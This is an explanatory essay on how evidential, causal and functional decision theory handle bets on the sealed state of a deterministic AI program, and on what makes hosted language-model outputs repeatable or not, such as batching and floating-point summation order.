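# Deterministic AI agents and bets on the facts that fix their own outputs

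## Programs, bets and three ways of evaluating a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among the available acts. Most of its famous problem cases concern people. A deterministic AI agent is a program whose stored contents, together with the rules of the machine that runs it, allow only one output. Anyone who has those contents has the facts that fix what the agent will do, and can offer it a bet on them.

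Philosophers already discuss such bets for humans. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed imagines a bet on whether the distant past determines that the bettor takes that very bet, and argues that a leading theory of rational choice picks the losing side. Nobody can look up the distant past in the required detail, so the case has remained a thought experiment. For software, however, the corresponding facts are stored in files. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights. AI systems might therefore often face situations that humans know only from philosophy.

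### The agent as a program

One run of an AI agent depends on four things. The program text, c, is the code. The weights, w, are the numbers set during training, which the code combines with its input. The input, x, is everything the agent receives, including the offer of the bet. The seed, s, is the number that starts the program's pseudo-random generator, so even the "random" steps follow from it. The snapshot consists of these four items as stored before the run.

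A snapshot does nothing by itself. The machine rules, R, are the specification that says which output each snapshot yields when the hardware and software work as intended. R therefore defines a function f, and the output of the run is

a = f(c, w, x, s)

where a is an act, such as "take Bet 1". The agent is deterministic if the snapshot and R leave only one possible a.

If the agent reads a web page or a camera feed partway through the run, it meets the definition only if someone records that material in advance or blocks it, because otherwise the snapshot lacks part of the input. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attaches the same condition to predicting a digital agent by running a duplicate: the environment must also be artificial, with no video from outside the computer, for instance. A program that draws its random numbers from physical noise also does not meet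 the definition. R is a specification, and a physical machine can violate it, for example when a stray particle flips a bit and the machine returns something other than f(c, w, x, s).

### Why a program with one possible output can still deliberate

An agent can still decide between two bets when only one output is possible. A chess program scores the available moves and plays the one with the highest score. Only one move can result, but it results from the scoring, and the program would play differently without it. Similarly, the agent's comparison of the two bets is part of f, so it helps determine which bet the agent takes.

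Not everyone accepts this as enough. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what to do in such a case if one's earlier character already settles the choice. Neal uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which need not imply indeterminism. Ahmed requires only that the agent be free in whatever sense makes it appropriate for a decision theory to advise her. That modest standard seems right for programs, because engineers have to build or train some rule for comparing options into an agent, and the choice of rule matters whatever one concludes about free will.

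A program can deliberate only while it lacks the value of its own output. While it is still weighing its options, that value does not exist anywhere in it, even if the program contains a complete description of itself. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point to a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that shows how to build programs that contain and manipulate accurate representations of their own text. Such a program can have a variable that stands for its own output, but it has to do the computation to get the variable's value.

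In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) offers a proof that any general method for finding out what deciders decide must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. He treats a decider as a program that takes a problem and answers yes or no within a time limit, where failing to answer in time counts as no. Suppose some method could work out, within the same limit, what any decider answers to any problem. Since programs and problems are both numbers, one can build a decider g that takes a number k, uses the method to find what decider k answers to problem k, and then gives the opposite answer. When g is given its own number, its answer is the opposite of the one the method gives for it. The method is therefore wrong about g, so no such method exists.

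The words "general" and "sometimes" limit the result considerably. Particular deciders can be very easy to predict. Lloyd's examples are a thermostat and himself. At one restaurant in Santa Fe, he studied the menu at length and always ordered the same dish, and his wife knew beforehand what it would be. The proof also doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider with a faster computer, who, Neal notes, could run a duplicate of a digital agent and predict its output perfectly before the agent finishes. The theorem is therefore stronger than deliberation requires, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent's output stays private. A seller of bets may well know the output while the buyer is still computing it.

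In the meantime, the agent can have beliefs about its own act, as it does about the weather. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes this idea. Its agents have beliefs over "universes", each of which specifies both the agent's policy and the environment. Evidence about the policy can then be evidence about the environment, and vice versa, most obviously when the environment contains an identical copy of the agent. The three theories below differ mainly in how much weight they say a choice should give to such evidence.

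### Three formulas

All three theories multiply the value of each possible result of an act by a probability, add the products, and recommend the act with the highest total. They differ only in which probability they use.

Let a be an act. Let N be a state of the world, from a list of states of which exactly one holds, such as "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Let u(a, N) be the utility of doing a when N holds, which for bets can be the payoff in dollars. Let Cr(N) be the agent's credence in N, meaning its degree of confidence from 0 to 1. The sign Σ means the sum of the expression over every N on the list.

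**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** scores an act by

Σ Cr(N | a) · u(a, N)

Here Cr(N | a) is the credence in N given a, which is Cr(N and a) divided by Cr(a). The formula is essentially the one Richard Jeffrey gave in 1965, which Armendt states in terms of an act's possible consequences. It measures how good the news would be that one had done a.

Since the formula divides by Cr(a), it is undefined for an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. Yudkowsky and Soares drop such acts from consideration. This has the awkward result that an EDT agent that starts out certain it will perform one act will perform that act, whatever else it believes. EDT can therefore compare acts only if the agent is uncertain which one it will perform.

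Choosing an act by a quantity that takes the act as given also seems circular. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, removes the apparent circularity by separating the agent's model of the world from the world itself. The model exists first, the agent computes the act from it, and the facts about what such agents do come afterwards. This order is literal for a program, which has the model as data before it returns anything. The separation also matters for bets, because the agent chooses using its model, but who pays depends on the facts.

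**Causal decision theory (CDT)** objects that evidence is the wrong guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does nothing to bring the second about. CDT counts only what the act brings about, and scores an act by

Σ Cr(a □→ N) · u(a, N)

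The expression a □→ N means "if the agent were to do a, N would hold". This version comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), and Ahmed uses it too. The conditional follows a convention that philosophers call non-backtracking, in which we suppose a different act by keeping the past as it was until shortly before the act, changing just enough to produce the act, and letting events run forward.

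The convention has a consequence on which much of the later argument rests. Suppose that N is a fact about the past, and compare two acts, a₁ and a₂. The situations that one considers in supposing a₁ and in supposing a₂ share the same past, so N holds in all of them or in none. Hence Cr(a₁ □→ N) = Cr(a₂ □→ N). One of the two acts is the one that the agent really performs, and for that act the supposed situation is simply the actual one, so both credences equal plain Cr(N). For any state that the act does not cause, the CDT formula therefore shrinks to

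Σ Cr(N) · u(a, N)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms built their versions of CDT in this form from the start, weighting each hypothesis about what lies outside the agent's influence by its prior credence. So if one act has a better outcome than another in every such state, it is the better choice under CDT, whatever the credences are. A file that someone stored before the run is a clear example of something the act does not cause.

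**Functional decision theory (FDT)** takes the object of choice to be the output of a computation, of which the physical act is one effect among possibly several. It scores an act by

Σ Cr(N | do(F = a)) · u(a, N)

F stands for the output of the agent's decision function on its present input. To apply the operator do(...), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, we take a diagram of what depends on what, set F to a, recompute everything that depends on F, and leave the rest alone. If a second machine computes the same function, its output in the diagram changes along with the agent's, although neither machine causally affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If we imagine that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum, we should imagine both calculators showing it.

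MacDermott and colleagues put the three theories on a single diagram. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and FDT intervenes on the rule that produces the decision. This makes FDT look closely related to CDT, but FDT has a problem that CDT does not. If a deterministic function returns a₁ on some input, then "it returned a₂ on that input" is logically false, and there is no agreed method for reasoning from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula takes the diagram of dependencies as given, and they describe deriving it from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

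### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction and is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent assigns the same probability to the opaque box being full whichever act it considers, so it calculates that taking both is always worth $1,000 more and takes both. An FDT agent supposes that the prediction varies with the output of its decision function, gets the same values as the EDT agent, and takes only the opaque box.

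Defenders of CDT know that their agents leave with less money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that the problem rewards irrationality. It may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, and still irrational to take one box once the money is in place. Sjölander considers a policymaker who can set the decision theory of a whole population. The predictor would expect "both boxes" more often if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT, and CDT earns more on average only if that difference in probability is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. The difference will normally be much larger than that when the predictor reads an agent's code, so the agent's designer would usually earn more by choosing EDT. It remains open whether the designer and the agent face the same question.

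CDT does not recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the participant in such detail that she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she gives each possibility a credence of one half, CDT favors one box by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that the simulated participant wants the original to get rich. Otherwise, CDT recommends taking both. Neal doubts that the lesson carries over directly to AI agents, because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to two minds or one. Still, the case shows that CDT's advice can depend on whether an agent can tell which run it is in.

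EDT and FDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem but different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Plain EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the craving gets no further evidence from smoking. CDT recommends smoking. FDT does too, because the lesion does not compute or model the agent's decision and so stays fixed when one supposes a different output. Under FDT, supposing a different output changes only the facts that depend on the agent's computation, not those merely correlated with it.

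The choice can also depend on what the agent has already seen. In a variant with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees two full boxes takes both under CDT. It also takes both under EDT, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Under FDT, it still takes only the large box. The same theory can therefore recommend different choices on the same bet, depending on whether the agent chooses before or after someone opens the file.

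### What a bet can be about, and how someone settles it

A bet consists of a statement, a payoff for each case, and a procedure by which the parties find out whether the statement is true. To settle the bet is to carry out the procedure and pay. For a deterministic agent, at least five kinds of fact can serve:

- **The snapshot as a whole.** The statement is that the stored code, weights, input and seed are such that the machine rules yield a certain act. A referee opens the stored file and works out the output.
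- **The log of another run.** The statement is that an earlier or parallel run of the same program returned a certain act. The referee reads the log.
- **The identity of the weights.** The statement is that the agent is running on one weight file and not on some other. The referee compares files.
- **The machine's obedience to its rules.** The statement is that the hardware really returned f(c, w, x, s). The referee needs an independent computation of f to compare with what came out.
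- **A prediction of the output.** The statement is that a forecaster wrote down a certain act before the run, whether by running a copy, by reading the code or by guessing. The referee opens the envelope.

The theories may treat these kinds of fact differently. The log of an earlier run is in the past, so CDT holds it fixed, while FDT lets it vary with the agent's output if both runs compute the same function. The identity of the weights might resemble the lesion, or it might be part of what defines the decision function. The contents of the snapshot and whether the machine follows its rules are listed separately, but they are connected. If the agent had acted otherwise, either the snapshot would have been different or the machine would have broken its rules, so someone who bets on one of these facts needs a view about the other.

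Software differs from people most in how the bet can be settled. If Ahmed's bettor is human, the only practical way to settle it is to watch what she does and infer what the past must have been like. That procedure assumes determinism and doesn't test anything. An independent check would need a record of her earlier state and a complete statement of the laws of nature, and nobody has either.

Better instruments would not close the gap entirely. Neal explains that in classical physics one could in principle measure every molecule of a person to any precision, without disturbing her, and calculate what she would do. In quantum physics, the wave function evolves deterministically, but the no-cloning theorem rules out duplicating it without disturbance. A coarser copy might be good enough if thought depends only on coarse features of the brain, but no one knows whether it does. Neal guesses that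 a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original.

Digital computers run on quantum hardware too, but engineers design them so that their states can be copied exactly. A referee can save a snapshot of the agent before it chooses, store it where no one can access it, and later run it again under rules that people wrote. Whether the agent acts the same way in both runs is then an engineering question that the referee can test.

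## A bet on the sealed state of a program

Ahmed's case has two characters. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and he tells Suzie that she must choose between two bets on P. Bet 1 stakes $1 at odds of 10 to 1, and Bet 2 stakes $10 at odds of 1 to 10. Both bets win if P is true, so they differ only in the sums:

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
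| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Before she chooses, Billy tells her that P, in the informal version, is the claim that yesterday's state of the world causes her to take Bet 2 now.

Suzie believes in what Ahmed calls soft determinism. She thinks that she chooses freely, in the modest sense described earlier, and also that the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together fix which bet she takes. She can therefore work out that if she takes Bet 1, the past did not make her take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She never wins or loses $10. *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that she should obviously take Bet 2, but that CDT tells her to take Bet 1.

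### What P says

Ahmed then makes P more precise. Suzie signals Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. T is Christmas Day in the year 10 million BC. P becomes the claim that some true proposition H about the intrinsic state of the world at T and some proposition L giving the laws of the actual world jointly determine that Suzie now lowers her hand.

A proposition is about the intrinsic state of the world at T if it has the same truth value in any two possible worlds that are exact duplicates at T. H and L determine an act if the act occurs in every possible world where both are true. Ahmed doesn't require that anyone be able to deduce the act from H and L, because a description of fields and particles may not mention hands.

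The phrase "the actual world" is rigid, which means that it refers to our world even when we are imagining a different one. CDT holds the past fixed, so to evaluate the bet that Suzie does not take, we have to imagine a tiny violation of our laws just before the act, such as a neuron firing that did not in fact fire. Our laws have an exception in that imagined world, so they are not its laws. If P were about "the laws, whatever they are", it could be true in our world and false in the imagined one, although the two have the same past. Since P is about our laws, its truth in the imagined world depends only on that world's state at T and what follows from that state under our laws.

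Ahmed illustrates this with a single electron. Suppose that, under our laws, Suzie lowers her hand in every world where the electron was in a certain state at T. P is then true in any world where the electron was in that state, even one where Suzie was never born. P's truth depends only on the past state, which CDT holds fixed when comparing her bets, so CDT has to treat P as something she cannot affect.

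### Sealing and rerunning the program

To put a program in Suzie's place, we can use a stored file instead of the state of the world in 10 million BC. The procedure has five steps:

1. A referee freezes the snapshot, which includes the text of the offer.
2. The referee publishes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that anyone with the file can compute. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so the referee can't swap the file later without others noticing.
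3. The program runs and returns "Bet 1" or "Bet 2".
4. The referee takes the stored copy, checks it against the hash and runs it on a second machine.
5. The bookmaker and the agent pay each other according to the rerun. If the rerun returns "Bet 2", the referee declares P true. Otherwise, the referee declares it false.

The machine rules define a function f, and S₂ is the set of all snapshots for which f gives Bet 2. P is now the statement that the sealed snapshot belongs to S₂.

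The offer can't include the hash, because the referee computes the hash from a file that contains the offer. The offer can instead refer to the snapshot as the file that the referee has sealed for this run. The program then knows what P means without knowing whether it is true.

In this version of Ahmed's case, the contents of the file replace H, the machine rules replace L, and the moment of sealing replaces T. The tiny violation of the laws becomes a one-off fault, such as a flipped bit, that makes the live run return the other bet. The rigid reading is also easier to state. Ahmed uses David Lewis's account of laws, on which laws are true by definition, so nothing that is violated counts as a law. Machine rules are a written specification, and a machine that breaks them doesn't change what they prescribe, so S₂ stays the same when we imagine a fault.

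The procedure assumes that a decision algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the essence of determinism. For now, we take this to be true and the agent to be sure of it, although reruns of real systems can be imperfect.

### What each theory chooses

Let p be the agent's credence that P is true. The referee sealed the file before the run, so a CDT agent uses the same p for both bets:

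Bet 1: 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: 1p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is. Kment derives the same two expressions for Ahmed's original case in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. The CDT agent takes Bet 1, the rerun also returns Bet 1, and the agent pays $1.

Experience doesn't help the agent. After a hundred losses it may be almost certain that P will be false again, but then it values Bet 1 at about −$1 and Bet 2 at about −$10, so it still takes Bet 1.

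A deterministic agent could have acted otherwise only if its snapshot had been different or a rule had been broken. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* traces CDT's trouble to this, because the agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, and so CDT seems to hold both fixed. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* traces the counterexamples to the same dilemma. In the program's case, CDT holds the file fixed and drops the assumption that the machine follows its rules. Bet 1 can win $10 only if the live run malfunctions.

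An EDT agent asks how likely P is given each choice. Given Bet 1, P is certainly false and the agent loses $1. Given Bet 2, P is certainly true and the agent wins $1, so the agent takes Bet 2.

An FDT agent also takes Bet 2, provided that P is a claim about what the agent's own function returns. The live run and the rerun compute the same function on the same input, so when the agent supposes that the function returns Bet 2, it supposes that both runs do. It would then win $1, whereas it would lose $1 if the function returned Bet 1.

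One could try to block this by writing out S₂ as an enormous list of files. FDT holds the contents of the sealed file fixed because they are the function's input rather than its output. If the list is fixed too, P no longer varies with the output, and Bet 1 is better again. But compiling the list requires working out what each file yields, which depends on the agent's function just as the rerun does. Whether an FDT agent should imagine a different list is a question about logical counterfactuals, for which FDT has no agreed method.

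### Adding the option not to bet

Ahmed does not let Suzie refuse to bet. In a variant that is not in his paper, the program can also return "no bet", which is worth $0, and P is still the proposition that the sealed snapshot yields Bet 2.

Bet 1 is now worth 11p − 1 dollars to a CDT agent, so the agent prefers it to no bet only if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. It never takes Bet 2, which is still worth $9 less than Bet 1. An agent that knows it follows CDT can work this out, so it concludes that p is 0, values Bet 1 at −$1, and declines to bet. The sure loss therefore requires either a forced choice or an agent that is unsure what it will do, such as a trained network with poor knowledge of its own dispositions. Even an unsure agent loses only if it acts on its initial estimate of p, because settling on Bet 1 gives it reason to lower p and reconsider.

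CDT and EDT still disagree even when the agent can decline to bet. If every payoff is raised by $2, Bet 1 pays $12 or $1 and Bet 2 pays $3 or −$8. A CDT agent that is sure it won't take Bet 2 now values Bet 1 at $1, which is better than declining. It takes Bet 1 and no longer loses money, but it receives only $1, while an EDT agent takes Bet 2 and receives $3.

Other bets can make a CDT agent lose money even when it is free to refuse them. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe Simone, who can accept or refuse a bet on a proposition about the past. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that it is true, but she knows that, if it is true, it determines that she will refuse.

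For a program, the corresponding statement is that the sealed snapshot yields "refuse". The more confident a CDT agent is that it will refuse this bet, the more it values accepting. At 99% confidence, it values accepting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. It therefore accepts, the rerun shows that its snapshot yields "accept", and it pays $10.

An agent that keeps reconsidering alternates between accepting and rejecting the bet, because accepting looks worse the more likely it thinks it is to accept. Sandgren and Williamson note that a version of CDT developed by James Joyce leaves the agent indifferent between the two options. They object that indifference is also a mistake, since Simone can only lose by accepting.

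### Who would offer the bets

Ahmed points out that a bookie could be certain of making $1 from anyone who raises her hand, and could repeat the offer indefinitely. But the bookie also pays $1 to everyone who lowers it. If customers must choose one of the bets, a bookie who accepts every customer makes money only if more than half of them take Bet 1. The bookie does even worse if customers can refuse, because CDT agents that know how they would choose stay away, while EDT and FDT agents accept and win $1 each.

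The bookmaker therefore needs to know in advance which customers will take Bet 1, perhaps by reading their code. A researcher might offer the bets to find out how a program chooses, and treat the payouts as the cost of the experiment.

Simone's bet is more attractive to a bookmaker, who pays nothing to those who refuse and collects $10 from those who accept. But if a program's snapshot yields "refuse" and a fault makes its live run return "accept", the bookmaker owes it $10,000, as much as a thousand losing customers pay.

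### Whether the bet is about the agent's own act

One might object that P looks like a claim about a file but is really about what the agent will do. Asking whether the snapshot yields Bet 2 amounts to asking what the agent will do, and the agent causes what it does. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) makes the related point that, for a chess program like the one described earlier, it is right to say both that the past determines the future and that the process going on in the computer does.

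*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's argument, raises the objection against the informal version of P, which says that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand. P is true only if she lowers her hand, so she can make P false by raising it. P is then under her control, so CDT also recommends Bet 2 and the case is not a counterexample to CDT.

According to the post, the phrase "the laws of the actual world" has a similar problem. It compares this to a bet on the statement that everything is just as it actually is. That bet pays $1 and seems impossible to lose, while the bet against the statement pays $10 if it wins. Someone about to bet on the statement could reason that, if she took the other bet instead, at least one thing would be different from how it actually is, so she would win $10. Her mistake is to switch between a reading on which the statement is trivially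 true and one on which it describes our world in every detail and is false of any world that differs at all.

According to the post, readers of Ahmed's case may likewise hear P as a claim about what Suzie will do, which makes Bet 2 obviously right, and then apply that verdict to a claim about the remote past. The post recommends spelling out P as a list of possible past states. The sealed bet comes close to this because it refers to a particular file and set of written rules.

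The post also objects to settling the bet by watching Suzie's hand. If Billy does that, the payoff depends on her hand and not on the past, so of course she should lower it. The rerun avoids this problem, as we can see by imagining a technician who tampers with the live run at the last moment and switches its output:

| Snapshot yields | Technician switches the output to | Payoff if the referee watches the act | Payoff if the referee reruns the file |
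|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 2 | Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 1 | Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

The two methods agree as long as the machine works. They differ in exactly the situations that CDT uses to evaluate the other bet. With a rerun, the live run determines which bet the agent holds but has no effect on whether it wins. The objection therefore succeeds against a bet that Billy settles by watching, but seems to fail against the sealed bet.

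However, the rerun raises a new difficulty for the standard CDT calculation, much like the one in Neal's simulation version of Newcomb's problem. The rerun gets exactly the same input as the live run, so the program can't determine which one it is. Adding a line that says "this is the live run" wouldn't help, because the rerun would get the same line.

Suppose the program has credence h that it is the rerun, and wants the original to make money in either case. If it is the live run, Bet 1 is better by $9. If it is the rerun, the original has already chosen its bet, and returning "Bet 2" makes P true, which is worth $11 whichever bet the original holds. CDT then recommends Bet 2 if 11h > 9(1 − h), that is, if h > 0.45. If h is one half, the program takes Bet 2 and wins $1.

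This result assumes that the agent might be the rerun, and Neal's doubt about whether two identical runs are two minds applies here too. If the agent is certain that it is the live run, Bet 1 keeps its $9 advantage.

A more radical response is that the agent does affect the past. On the agency theory of causation, causes are whatever agents can use to control things, and Suzie's act counts as a cause of the state of the world at T. CDT then recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that, under determinism, every action would have to be a cause of all its own determining causes, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all. In the sealed bet, the program's choice today would have to affect a file whose hash the referee published last week.

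### Two replies from defenders of causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson agree with Ahmed that Bet 2 is right, but they want to keep most of CDT. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory adds a step before the usual calculation. For each act, the agent leaves out the states in which it could perform that act only by violating the laws, then rescales its credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1. On the standard table, this leaves only the −$1 for Bet 1 and only the +$1 for Bet 2, so the agent takes Bet 2. EDT gives the same numbers, but Sandgren and Williamson offer a different reason, which is that it is futile to try to bring about something that the laws rule out. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, every combination of act and prediction is possible, so the agent leaves out no states and takes both boxes, as CDT recommends.

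This theory's advice is less clear for a real program. If the live run returns Bet 1 from a snapshot that yields Bet 2, the machine has broken its specification but not the laws of nature, since stray particles do flip bits. Sandgren and Williamson discuss an agent who is 99% confident, but not certain, that the past determines her choice in this way. If she may ignore only outcomes she is certain would violate the laws, she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should take Bet 2. If she must know that an outcome would violate the laws, the answer depends on what she knows. A program on reliable hardware can be far more than 99% confident, but it is still not certain, so what it should choose depends on which standard is right, and Sandgren and Williamson leave that open.

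Kment argues that Sandgren and Williamson's theory also fails in some cases where the agent is certain. Suppose someone tossed a biased coin yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance of tails. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you keep your arm down. Raising your arm is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1. Under determinism, raising your arm wins only if the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins only if it landed tails, so you should keep it down. But each act could lawfully lead to either winning or losing, so according to Kment the theory has no outcome to exclude. It therefore gives the same recommendation as CDT, which is to raise your arm, because CDT values raising it at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, where p is the probability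 of P.

Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision doesn't affect. The agent then reasons like an EDT agent to the extent that it thinks those facts determine its act, and like a CDT agent otherwise. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon questions whether Sandgren and Williamson's theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Handling bets on the laws themselves requires a further repair, which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes.

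Other defenders of CDT accept that the agent should take Bet 1 and lose. On this view, the sealed bet is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. It would be good news for the agent if P were true, but the agent can do nothing to make it true, and Bet 1 pays more either way. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* leans towards this verdict when the bet is clearly about the past, although it ends by tentatively suggesting that there is no fact about what one should do. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that higher average returns don't show much, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better than the other. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse.

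Ahmed answers that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. Their preference is fairly weak evidence if they took P to be a claim about Suzie's act.

Kment reports a separate argument by Joyce for Bet 1, about an agent who is highly confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce says the agent has no real choice if determinism is true, so it should deliberate as though determinism were false. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, an agent who is almost certain of determinism should bet against it, which seems absurd. Similar reasoning would have a program on a reliable machine choose as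 though the machine were about to malfunction.

As in Newcomb's problem, accepting the loss is harder to defend from the position of the program's designer. The designer's choices cause the sealed file's contents, so CDT itself recommends building a program that takes Bet 2 if the designer expects it to face the forced bet.

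## Whether a hosted language model can be offered such bets

The sealed bet works only if the referee's rerun returns what the live run returned. This is easy to arrange for a small program on one computer. But the AI agents that most people use are large language models on shared servers, and these often give different replies to the same message. Whether anyone can offer such a model the bet depends on why its replies differ and who could prevent that.

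### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the network assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. The probability of a token with logit z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0, by convention, the server always takes the top one.

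Random draws are compatible with the sealed bet, because the snapshot includes the seed. But the server must keep each request's random numbers separate. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that ties the random number generator to the request rather than to its slot on the processor, so a request gets the same random numbers wherever it runs.

Nearly all hosted models give varying replies even at temperature 0, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab. One would expect that setting, or a stored seed, to make the output repeatable. The explanation for the variation starts with how computers add numbers.

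### How other people's requests change a reply

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, a total can depend on the order of addition. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

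The operations that a language model needs to produce text normally add their numbers in a fixed order, as long as the server processes the same group of requests. Horace He therefore argues against the common explanation that outputs vary because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their work in an unpredictable order. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same bits each time.

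A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size depends on how busy the server is. Zhao and colleagues illustrate how batch size can affect a result with a request that requires the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in the batch, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each processor handles whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits, which is enough to change the next token when two tokens are almost tied. The model then continues from a different text.

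He's team measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

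The server in this experiment was deterministic even before the repair, in the sense that an identical stream of requests from all its users would have produced identical replies. A referee who seals only one user's request has an incomplete snapshot, because it omits the traffic that arrived alongside that request. Unlike a hardware fault, the effect of this traffic does not break the machine rules. A provider could in principle seal the traffic too, but to settle a $1 bet it would have to store other customers' requests with their timing and replay them all.

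### Repeatable inference and its price

The simplest solution is to give the agent a machine to itself, so that each run has a batch of one. A researcher with an open model can do this easily, but a provider would leave expensive hardware mostly idle by doing so. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to get repeatable replies from busy servers.

He's repair uses "batch-invariant" operations. On one GPU with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took 61.5% longer than the standard software, which is a loss in throughput of about 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly gives the loss in throughput as 61.5%. It puts the overhead of a later implementation, in the serving program SGLang, at about 34%.

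The slowdown can be much larger on a server with mixed traffic. If one request in a batch needs a repeatable reply, every request has to go through the slower operations. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), this cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens the fast way, periodically checks them with a fixed procedure, and goes back when the tokens and the check disagree. Its slowdown depends on how many requests need repeatability, which would suit a server that only occasionally handles a sealed bet.

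CoRun keeps the fast operations and fixes the batch size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It also processes each user's prompt separately. In one measurement with 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with CoRun. Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability by giving each of three large models 32 prompts, first one at a time and then all together, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6. Each prompt produced the same reply both ways. However, the replies were at most eight tokens long, and the differences in the Feynman test appeared only at the 103rd token. The tokens' exact probabilities also matched, which partly makes up for the short replies, because comparing probabilities can reveal a rounding difference before it changes any token.

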